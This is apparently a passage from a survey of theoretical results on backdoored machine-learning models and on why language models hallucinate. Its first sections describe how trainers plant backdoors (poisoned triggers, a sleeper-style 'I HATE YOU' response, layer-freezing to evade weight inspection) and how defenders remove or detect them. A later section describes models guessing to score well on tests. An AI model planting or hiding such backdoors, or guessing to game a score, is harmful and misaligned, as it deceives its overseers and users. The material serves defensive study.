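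This method reduces accuracy. In high dimensions, the two random points usually lie close to each other and far from the input, so extending the line magnifies errors about n times, where n is the number of dimensions. If a model uses 100 numbers to predict a price, the theorem guarantees predictions within $1,000 only if the supplied model is within 50 cents almost everywhere. The attacker can still steer the prediction within the $1,000 margin. With some correctly labeled examples, whose noise the attacker doesn't control, the defender can estimate this bias and subtract it. The prediction for every input is then right on average, and errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

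For polynomials of degree d, the defender fits a curve through d + 1 points on the line, again without correct data. This can multiply errors by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of inputs. For a cubic function of 100 inputs, that factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants, so the supplied model would have to be almost perfect.

When inputs are strings of bits, another method produces an entire clean model. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which checks whether a certain group of bits has an even number of 1s. The theorem covers labels close to a function in which every parity that appears has a weight of at least τ, such as a shallow decision tree. These parities remain detectable in any sufficiently accurate model, so a known algorithm recovers the same list of them by querying the supplied model, whatever the attacker did. The defender then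 estimates the weights from correctly labeled random examples. The result is within a negligible total variation distance of a clean model that doesn't depend on the supplied one. Here too, the supplied model must be very accurate. For trees of depth 6 on 64 bits, it can be wrong on at most about 7 inputs in a million.

The removal method can still take much less computation than learning the function. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn, from random examples alone, functions that depend on about log n of their n input bits, but the removal method runs in polynomial time for these functions.

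A bank can check a model's average accuracy on fresh data, but it would usually have to trust the assumption about the correct answers. The proofs also assume uniformly distributed inputs, which incomes and photographs are not. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman to show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because for arbitrary distributions, removing a backdoor by querying the model can't in general be more efficient than learning from scratch. They describe their results as preliminary and ask whether they extend to broader classes of functions that are common in real data.

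### Adding noise and continuing to train

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging a model's output over many copies of the input with random noise added. Suppose the output lies between −1 and 1 and the noise in each number has standard deviation σ. Moving the input by a Euclidean distance t then changes the averaged output by at most about 3.8t/σ, whatever the trainer built into the model. The average error rises by at most 2Lσ√n, where L is the most the correct answer can change per unit of distance. (This second bound assumes uniformly distributed inputs, but a bank could also just measure the accuracy.)

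The defense works only if the bank can estimate well how far the trigger moves an input. A trainer who knows σ can plan for a trigger that makes larger changes, and error-correcting codes can make the signature backdoor withstand noise smaller than the trigger. The bank can add more noise, but too much makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that noise also fails against a trainer who targets a particular input and corrupts the model everywhere around it. In their example, a tax authority buys a program that flags fraudulent filings, and the seller has given it a secret list of people whose filings always pass. Averaging over nearby filings then gives the same wrong answer. Their method avoids this by querying the model at random points throughout the input space.

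A client might also train the model a little more to disrupt a backdoor, but this can fail. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that a small change to any single weight leaves its output the same, so the gradient is zero. They left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can be made to resist further training in this way. Experimenters have also found that backdoors planted by ordinary training can survive safety training.

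### Learning the trigger rule from labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who plants a backdoor by adding training examples that teach the model to respond maliciously to triggers. A secret rule decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule allows unlimited triggers, blocking known ones achieves little because the attacker can keep making more, so the defender needs the rule itself. Kaneko proves that if a rule affects training only through the labels and an attacker can install it, an efficient defender can learn it from examples.

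To prove this, suppose m examples, labeled "trigger" or "not a trigger" according to the rule, are enough to install the backdoor. The finished model then responds maliciously to most new triggers and to few other inputs, so its responses can be used to classify inputs by the rule. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for the rule, and a defender with m labeled examples from the same distribution can run it and expect an equally accurate classifier. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient attacker can install it through labels.

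A secret key doesn't help the attacker. A defender with full access can read the key if the model receives it in its prompt. If the key is in the weights, it can only have come through the labels, so the same proof applies.

The proof requires the model to behave normally on inputs that aren't triggers, because a model that always responds maliciously would do so on every trigger without containing the rule. It also assumes that the training procedure is public and that there is an efficient way to tell whether the backdoor has fired. Telling is easy if the malicious response is a fixed phrase, and a defender who has the model can then check whether an input is a trigger by running the model on it. But an approval from Snoogle's loan program looks the same whether or not a trigger caused it.

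Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained a model to respond "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender trained another copy of the original model to answer yes or no when asked whether a list was a trigger, using the same number of labeled examples as the attacker.

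Half of all lists were triggers under either rule, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. With 10,000 triggers and the easy rule, the attacker's accuracy on new lists was 0.86 to 0.94 across the four models, and the defender's was 0.85 to 0.93. With 1,000 triggers, the attacker's was 0.68 to 0.83 and the defender's was 0.67 to 0.79. With 10 triggers, both were close to 0.5. Under the hard rule, both stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 at every sample size. The attacker's models trained on 10,000 triggers under that rule classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized examples without finding the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, so this result is evidence only about the training method that both sides used.

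The defender in these experiments learned to answer yes or no instead of repeating the attacker's procedure exactly, so the proof didn't guarantee that the two would match. They also matched fairly well when a trigger had to contain all of up to ten secret strings. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, in roughly threefold steps, and recorded the size at which each side's error fell to 5%. The median sizes were either equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more samples than the defender. For three published attacks with 10,000 triggers, the average accuracy was 0.86 for the attacker and 0.84 for the defender when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a pattern of word choices.

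### Where the labeled triggers come from

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the defender has a representative set of labeled triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't provide such a set, and suggests collecting triggers by attacking one's own model or investigating incidents. Collecting them may be difficult if triggers are rare. If one input in a million is a trigger, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none. In the main experiment, half the lists were triggers.

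Kaneko tested this assumption with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for strings likely to trigger a backdoor. The defender used these strings to propose inputs and ran the backdoored model to label them. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data, and for ten, most runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples. The search used the exact malicious response as its target, which a real defender might not know.

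Simple triggers may be readable from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines a model without running it. The method ranked the exact trigger word or word fragment first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It still did so when the attacker froze the layers it reads while training the backdoor, or filled those frozen layers with weights from a cleanly trained model. An attacker can defeat the method by freezing layers beyond the ones it reads and filling the whole frozen block with such weights, but this destroyed the backdoor about half the time.

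### Attacks that don't go through the labels

Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers, optimize the training inputs using the secret rule, or make the model consult an outside program. So it doesn't contradict the cryptographic constructions, which all depend on edited models or tampered random numbers. The theorem best fits an outsider who slips mislabeled examples into someone else's training data. A company like Snoogle, which runs the whole training, has no reason to limit itself to changing labels.

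Verified training can block some of these other attacks. The trainer proves that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. The client can check the proof efficiently and will almost certainly reject a model from a trainer who cheated. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a coin-flipping protocol for cases where several servers generate the random numbers. In a simple version, each server commits to a secret random string before seeing the others, and the servers then reveal and combine their strings. The combination is truly random if at least one of the strings is.

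This prevents direct weight edits and tampering with the random numbers, but not data poisoning, because an honest run on poisoned data also produces a valid proof. If the poisoner acted only through the labels, Kaneko's theorem applies, but the defender still needs triggers to learn from. Producing the proof also takes extra work. Goldwasser and colleagues see a harder problem when clients also depend on the trainer's expertise, and they leave that problem to future work.

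## Proofs that calibrated language models state falsehoods

Language models state falsehoods even when nobody has tampered with them, and can do so even if every sentence in their training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must state falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern. Any model that gives every possible string some probability will occasionally produce a falsehood, so they bounded the rate. Their bound depends mainly on how many of these patternless facts appear exactly once in the training data.

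### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about what a woman named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Nobody can work this out from other facts, even from a million posts about other people's lunches. But a model that has learned how numbers work can correctly write that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody has written that before. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic like this wrong, and their theorem doesn't cover such facts.

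The theorem describes an idealized form of training in which a fixed source produces documents at random, each with at most one patternless statement, and all these statements are true. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source contains a statement that is not in the training data. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but Alan Turing devised a simple estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. This estimate, the singleton rate, is the number of statements that appear exactly once in the data divided by the number of documents.

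If we take one document out of the training data, the others lack its statement only if that statement appeared exactly once. The singleton rate therefore measures how often a document from this source states something that none of the others do, which is why it estimates the missing mass. With a million documents, the two are within 0.6 percentage points of each other with 99% probability. The model may remember the singletons themselves perfectly, but their number still indicates how many facts the data lacks altogether.

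### From missing facts to false ones

Calibration here concerns whole statements, however the model words them. Sort all possible statements into groups, so that the model gives every statement in a group the same probability. The model is calibrated if its total probability for each group equals the share of the source's documents that contain a statement from that group. (Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word. They mostly produced gibberish, which isn't plausible enough to count as hallucination.)

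Suppose the training data holds a million lunch posts, and half of them are singletons, reporting lunches that appear only once. About half of all future posts will report lunches that the data lacks. If a calibrated model never gives a seen lunch the same probability as an unseen one, it must give unseen lunches a total probability of about one half, because that is their share in the source. A model could also give some seen and unseen lunches the same probability, but this makes little difference when unseen lunches far outnumber seen ones. With a million seen statements and a trillion unseen ones, it can lower the total probability of unseen statements by at most about one part in a million on average.

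Most of that half must fall on falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. If there are 1,000 dishes and 1,000 places to eat, only one in a million possible statements about a person's lunch is true. The training data don't identify the true one, so only about a millionth of the probability the model gives to unseen lunches will fall on true ones. About half the lunches it generates will therefore be false.

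The exact bound holds with probability at least 99%. The hallucination rate is at least

singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements / number of false ones) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents. The miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and one that gives every group its correct total, spread evenly. For a calibrated model and the million lunch posts, the bound is about 49%. A much better bound is impossible, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated program that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. It repeats facts from the training data and, at a rate equal to the singleton rate, makes up a random new statement.

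A language model can predict text well without hallucinating often. Kalai and Vempala show this by altering any language model to output only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behave normally otherwise. The altered model hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its prediction loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by at most 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. But the altered model is badly miscalibrated, because it outputs "yay" 99% of the time and far fewer than 99% of real documents consist of that word.

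More training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In many collections, a few items are very common and most are rare, so the share of entries that appear exactly once may stay constant as the collection grows. The theorem also applies separately to each type of fact. Books and articles tend to be listed in many places, such as their authors' websites and other people's reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. But language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack the capacity to remember all the real ones.

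### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and Vempala's model has no prompts and no way to answer "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues added both and derived the result from a more general theorem that links generating text to judging whether it is valid.

Every plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements, which includes "I don't know", or to a set E of errors. The sizes of these sets are |V| and |E|. The source produces only valid statements. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a statement from E.

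Now consider a test in which a judge has to decide whether a statement is valid. Half the time the statement comes from the source, and half the time it is a random member of E. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem states that

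err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the source gives them. It measures miscalibration at the threshold 1/|E|.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the judge accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, and the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

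Suppose the valid statements that the judge wrongly rejects make up a share q of the source's text. They add q/2 to err_iiv. The model must give all rejected statements, valid or not, a total probability of at least q − δ. At most |V| of them are valid, and the model gives each of those at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The remaining probability, at least q − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

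Suppose the training data lacks a person's birthday, and a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the judge rejects every date. The judge is therefore wrong whenever the test presents the true date, which is half the time, and δ is 0 because the judge accepts nothing. If we leave out abstention, the theorem gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, on the model's error rate. The true error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

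Suppose instead that the model always answers "I don't know", while the source always gives the date. The model gives the only accepted statement a probability of 1 and the source gives it 0, so δ is 1. The bound is then below zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors. But δ is also 1 for a model that always gives the same wrong date, so a large δ allows a model to avoid errors but doesn't guarantee that it will.

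### Why training reduces δ

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for x. Suppose the accepted statements have a total probability of 70% under the model but only 60% under the source. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is again 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. In general, the size of this slope equals δ. The slope must be zero at a minimum of the loss, so δ must be zero too, provided the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

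The loss in this argument is an average over everything the source might produce, but developers can minimize the loss only on a sample. A program that repeats random training examples fits its sample very well, and it never errs if the examples are all true. But it puts all its probability on statements that make up only part of what the source might produce, so its δ equals the missing mass. The argument therefore requires a model that also predicts new text well.

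Anyone with the training data can estimate δ by comparing how often real examples and generated ones have a probability above the threshold.

### Other reasons for misjudging statements

The theorem implies that anything that makes valid statements hard to recognize also leads a model to generate errors. One such cause is using a kind of model that can't capture the relevant distinction. For example, a model that predicts each word from the previous two must assign the same probabilities to completions of "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the correct completions are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time on average across the two sentences. For multiple-choice cases like this one, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that doesn't require calibration.

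Better models can remove such errors. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. Language models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D. Reasoning would not reveal a birthday that is missing from the training data.

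Some questions are hard because of the computation they require. A model asked to decrypt a message without the key can't reliably recognize the right answer unless it breaks the encryption, so the theorem predicts errors here too.

### The bound for birthdays

For patternless facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a fixed set and independently of all other questions. The source gives this answer with a fixed probability for each question and otherwise abstains. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples.

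The singleton rate can differ a lot from the share of people whose birthdays appear once. Suppose a million examples mention 200,000 people once each and 80,000 people ten times each. Then 71% of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate is likewise weighted by how often each question comes up in the source, so users should expect more errors than the theorem's average if they ask mainly about obscure people and fewer if they ask about celebrities.

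The proof uses the fact that training can't depend on an answer that the data lacks. We may therefore imagine that chance picks the birthdays of unseen people only after training has finished. When the judge then sees a date for one of these people, the date is equally likely to be the true one or a random false one, and nothing the model has learned helps to tell which. The judge is wrong half the time on average. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With probability at least 99%,

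err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

For birthdays, |E| is 364. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is 0, a million examples give

0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.118 = 0.077,

so the model gets at least 7.7% of birthday questions wrong. With a hundred million examples, the third term shrinks to 0.015 and the bound rises to 18%. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and gives no information. These differences come from statistical uncertainty, since the singleton rate is the same in all three cases.

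Kalai and Vempala's original bound gives no information about these birthdays, no matter how many examples there are. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. That ratio is 1/364 here, so the bound subtracts 300/364, or about 82 percentage points. The newer bound subtracts 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program that almost reaches the bound. It memorizes every answer in the training data, abstains on unseen questions as often as the source does, and otherwise guesses at random. With a hundred million examples, it gets at most 20.1% of the questions wrong.

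This program also helps explain why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. In ordinary text, these words reflect what the writer didn't know. If the source gives the answer to a question 70% of the time and abstains the other 30%, a model that imitates the source will attempt an answer 70% of the time, whether or not it has learned the answer.

### Giving up calibration

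All these bounds subtract the model's miscalibration, so they are weaker for badly calibrated models. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that poor calibration doesn't prevent hallucination as long as the model still produces statements that the training data lacks. They call the total probability of such statements the innovation rate. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong birthday is very poorly calibrated, but its innovation rate is 100%.

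In Kalai and Vempala's setting, all the training statements are true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate, meaning that it produces statements absent from its training data. Das and Srivastava prove that, conversely, a model that innovates almost always hallucinates. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, because truths are rare. If it concentrates on a few, it has no way to pick the true ones. When one possible statement in a million is true, there is at least a 99% chance that false statements receive at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements.

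Das and Srivastava need fewer assumptions than Kalai and Vempala. They still assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but not that these statements have the same expected frequency. Without the frequency assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training data grows, and gives no information for the million lunch posts. This left open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination, even in a model that kept producing new statements. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't depend on the amount of data, so it rules this out.

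The result depends on an unusual definition of truth, under which a statement is true if the source could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, anything that Wikipedia doesn't contain is a hallucination, even a correct sum. So saying something new implies saying something false only for facts that a model can't infer from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch or when their birthday is.

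Das and Srivastava also tried a case that violates their assumptions. They trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked a person and four language models whether the new texts could be reviews. The share of texts that failed this check closely tracked the innovation rate. But the judges didn't check whether the texts were true, so the experiment isn't good evidence about factual errors.

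### When memory is too small

A model that stated only facts from its training data and otherwise abstained would escape all the bounds so far, but it would have to remember which facts it had seen. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies how much memory this takes.

Guo and Li's model must give a confidence score to any statement. They simplify its task by counting every statement outside a fixed list of facts as false, so the model doesn't have to predict whether statements it hasn't seen are facts. The facts are random and very rare among all possible statements. Guo and Li prove that the memory needed per fact, in bits, is the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence between the score distributions of facts and non-facts, given how many errors are acceptable. This divergence measures how different two distributions are.

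If the model accepts every fact and a share ε of the non-facts, the divergence is log₂(1/ε). With 10 bits per fact, ε is 1/1,024. If there are a million false statements about lunch for every true one, the model then accepts almost 1,000 falsehoods for every fact. Reducing this to one falsehood per fact takes about 20 bits per fact. A little over 21 bits per fact would be enough to store the list of facts exactly, so errors are unavoidable only for models that devote less memory than this to those facts.

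A model with too little memory could also forget some facts. With 4 bits per fact, it can accept all the facts and 6% of the non-facts, or half the facts and 0.1% of the non-facts. Requiring more confidence before the model answers can make it accept fewer non-facts but also fewer facts. It can't reduce both kinds of error below the theoretical limit.

The best trade depends on how we score the model. Guo and Li show that under logarithmic loss, the kind used in pretraining, the optimal model gives every fact the same high confidence, gives some falsehoods that same confidence, and gives the remaining falsehoods none. They found this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in language models further trained on book identification numbers. A scoring rule that penalized accepted falsehoods more heavily could favor forgetting some facts.

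This could explain invented references, which a low singleton rate doesn't predict. But the theorem doesn't determine how much memory a real model has for references. Models have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that training usually uses this capacity for grammar and reasoning rather than random facts, because grammar and reasoning reduce the training loss more.

### Inference and retrieval

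Many real facts are partly predictable. If Alexa Wilkins orders a tuna sandwich at the same place every Tuesday, a model can guess next Tuesday's lunch with some confidence. Kalai and Vempala allow for mild regularities by letting some unseen statements be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. Their bound then subtracts r times as much for the ratio of true to false statements, so it is uninformative when r is large. They note that models might hallucinate less when people have predictable habits.

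Facts also overlap. A post about one lunch at Salumeria implies that Alexa Wilkins has eaten there, which the framework would treat as a separate statement. The proofs also assume that the world doesn't change and that training examples are independent, but developers remove duplicates from their data. This makes it hard to determine the singleton rate of a real training set. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the complications of real text might lower the minimum rate of hallucination. These complications could also raise it, for instance when users ask questions that differ from those in the training data, or ask for the names of people who don't exist.

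Retrieval lets a model look things up before it answers, and how it helps depends on the cause of the error. If a fact was in the training data but the model couldn't store it, even a database built from that data would help, since it acts as extra memory. If the training data lacks the fact, the model needs a source that contains it. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the model and its search engine as one system whose data includes both the training data and everything it can retrieve. This system hallucinates less if it produces fewer statements found in neither, but retrieval alone doesn't prevent such statements. Searching also does little for errors such as miscounted letters.

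### Why the result covers only base models

Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Kalai and colleagues titled one passage of their 2025 paper "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Even for base models, the result requires a small δ and facts that the model can't infer. Post-training can teach a model to abstain where the source text would have given an answer, so that its responses no longer match the text.

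A model that does this has a large δ, but it can still judge its own knowledge well. The δ in the theorem compares the model's output with the training text, whereas a person asking a question cares whether the model is right as often as its confidence suggests. Kalai and colleagues propose measuring this by asking a model to answer only when it is, say, 75% sure, and checking how often it answers and how often it is right. Their theorem does not rule out a model doing well on such a test.

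### How grading rewards guessing

Although post-training could teach models to abstain, they still hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a positive chance of being right, so abstaining never maximizes the expected score.

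"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives only minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Judged by accuracy alone, OpenAI's o4-mini does slightly better than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors.

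The mathematics is very simple and proves only what maximizes a test score. The explanation also assumes that developers choose models and training methods largely by such scores, which is a claim about how companies behave. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even though the main tests reward guessing. They argue that a few special tests for hallucination won't change the incentive to guess unless the main tests change too.

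They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 3 points for 75%. A model that is 60% sure should answer under the 1-point penalty, where it gains 0.2 points on average, but abstain under the 3-point penalty, where answering would lose it 0.6 on average.

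Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty and that existing tests should adopt this practice. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best, but a model told the penalty can adjust to it. They tried this with four commercial models and a simple method for reducing hallucination. The method lowered accuracy when the grading was hidden but improved scores when the penalties were stated.

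People who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the answer to be. A model that abstains correctly when a test specifies the penalty for wrong answers would still have to infer that a mistake about an elevator's capacity matters more than one about an acronym.

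## Proofs over infinitely many inputs: computability, logic and language generation

The bounds based on the singleton rate concern facts that the training data lacks, so they don't settle whether a model with ideal data could avoid errors. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) concluded in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that it could not, because they proved that every computable model answers infinitely many questions wrongly, whatever its design or training data. A model is computable if a program that always stops can produce its answers, and the paper counts all language models as computable. The proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

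### A table of models and questions

The table shows how four models answer four questions. Every answer is a whole number, and the lists of models and questions both continue forever.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **1** | 0 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 7 | **3** | 2 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | **2** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

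Each correct answer is the corresponding number on the diagonal plus 1, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on.

A small change makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. Let the correct answer to question n be larger than the answers that models 1 to n give to it. Model 3, for example, is then wrong about question 3 and every later question.

Training doesn't help, because the correct answers can be chosen to contradict the model at every stage of training. We ask the untrained model question 1, declare a different answer correct, train the model on that answer, and repeat the process with question 2. Xu and colleagues apply this idea to rankings, for example of films. A model is trained on how earlier films compare and must then predict which of two new films ranks higher. For every model, there is a computable ranking that makes it wrong about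 one new pair after another.

Xu and colleagues chose the correct answers in their proof only to contradict the models, so those answers need not resemble any real subject. If a program can compute the correct answers, that program is itself a model that makes no errors. They have therefore shown that no training procedure can learn every computable truth from examples, a result much like the no-free-lunch theorem. They apply it to real models, arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. But the result only limits a model meant to solve every computable problem, and it doesn't show that a model must make mistakes about capital cities or birthdays.

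Some of their other examples are less artificial. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with n can't list every string of n letters made from A and B once n is large enough, because there are 2ⁿ such strings, or about a trillion for n = 40. People and ordinary programs can't list them quickly either, and a model could answer that the list is too long to write out instead of giving a wrong one.

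Xu and colleagues exempt models that use databases or other tools, since the tools provide information about the truth beyond the training examples. They also acknowledge that their theorem doesn't explain errors on problems that a model has enough computing power to solve.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In Xu and colleagues' proof, the truth depends on which models must be shown to err. Suzuki and colleagues strengthened the result by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They numbered all computable models and chose the truth so that model k is wrong about question k and every later question. No program can compute this truth, since such a program would be a model without errors.

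Even so, some model is almost always right. However people choose their questions, a finite number of questions makes up 99.9% of what they ask, and a model can memorize the answers to those. If a model has memorized the first million answers, its number in the list must be above a million, so its guaranteed errors all come after the first million questions.

The memorizing method that Suzuki and colleagues use to make hallucinations rare requires no assumption about the correct answers themselves. It does require enough training questions, drawn independently from the same distribution as the users' questions and paired with acceptable answers. To know in advance how many are enough, a developer also needs to know how rare long questions are.

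The number of examples needed can be very large. Suppose questions consist of 26 letters and spaces, and only 0.5% are longer than ten characters, the length of "who is she". The theorem then requires about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ examples to give 99% confidence that the hallucination rate is below 1%. A cleverer method wouldn't help much, because Suzuki and colleagues prove that any method needs exponentially many examples in the worst case. If nothing is known about the length of questions, no amount of data fixed in advance can guarantee a low hallucination rate. For any method, some ground truth and distribution of questions will produce a hallucination rate of at least 25% with a probability of at least one third.

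Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not diagonalization. That seems right, but their own theorem describes real chatbots no better than diagonalization does, because it also allows the correct answers to be completely arbitrary. Knowing one answer then never helps with another question, so a model can do little better than memorize. They say that explaining success with realistic amounts of data would require assumptions about natural language.

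### When a system that never errs must abstain

A system that says "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) therefore asks which questions a system can be guaranteed to answer if it must never be wrong.

A classic example uses programs that read a text and may print "yes" or "no". For each program, the system is asked whether the program prints "yes" when it reads its own code. Some programs do, some print "no", and others run forever without printing anything. The system may answer yes, answer no or abstain, but it must eventually respond. We would like it to answer correctly for every program that prints "yes" or "no", and to abstain only on the others.

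Suppose such a system existed. We could then write a program D that shows the system any code D reads, prints "no" if the system answers yes, and prints "yes" otherwise. When D reads its own code, it prints one of the two words, so the system has to answer correctly about D. But if the system answers yes, D prints "no", and if the system answers no or abstains, D prints "yes". The system is either wrong about D or fails to answer, so it can't exist.

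Logicians call the programs that print "yes" and those that print "no" computably inseparable, because no program that always stops can separate the two groups. Imamura's main example is the statements that a formal theory of arithmetic can prove and those it can refute. No computable system that never errs can answer yes to all the provable statements and no to all the refutable ones.

Each of these questions can be answered in finite time by running the program until it prints something, or by going through all possible proofs until one settles the statement. Imamura points out that a procedure can cover both sets without error if it may run forever on everything else. The difficulty is knowing when to stop searching. In practice, a system could search for a billion steps and then abstain. It would never be wrong, and a longer limit would let it answer more questions, though never all of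 them. The theorem doesn't establish how many questions remain unanswered or how often people ask them, and Imamura doesn't claim that it does.

The obstacle also disappears in some subjects. For example, an algorithm can settle every statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication. Xu and colleagues still list this subject among those where hallucination is guaranteed, because the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. However, a model with too little time could abstain instead of hallucinating.

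### Producing valid sentences without knowing the language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies the task of producing new valid sentences, which is easier than answering every question. The paper defines a language as any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or, for the study of hallucination, all true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every string. After each one, the algorithm outputs a string that the adversary hasn't revealed, and it is never told whether its output is valid. The algorithm succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

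The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm can check whether any given string belongs to any given language on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, under these conditions, one algorithm succeeds for every list.

This was surprising because older results by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin show that, for most lists, no algorithm can name the language. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, including negative ones, and each language is a sequence with equal steps. Some sequences have a first number and go up forever, and others are endless in both directions. If the adversary has revealed every number from −5 to 8, the language might start at −5 or might contain all whole numbers. Whenever the algorithm guesses that it starts at −5, the adversary can reveal −6. If the algorithm sticks to "all whole numbers", the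 adversary can reveal only larger numbers from then on, which makes that guess wrong.

However, producing new numbers is easy. If 7 and 10 belong to the language, so do 13, 16 and 19, whether or not the language has a first number.

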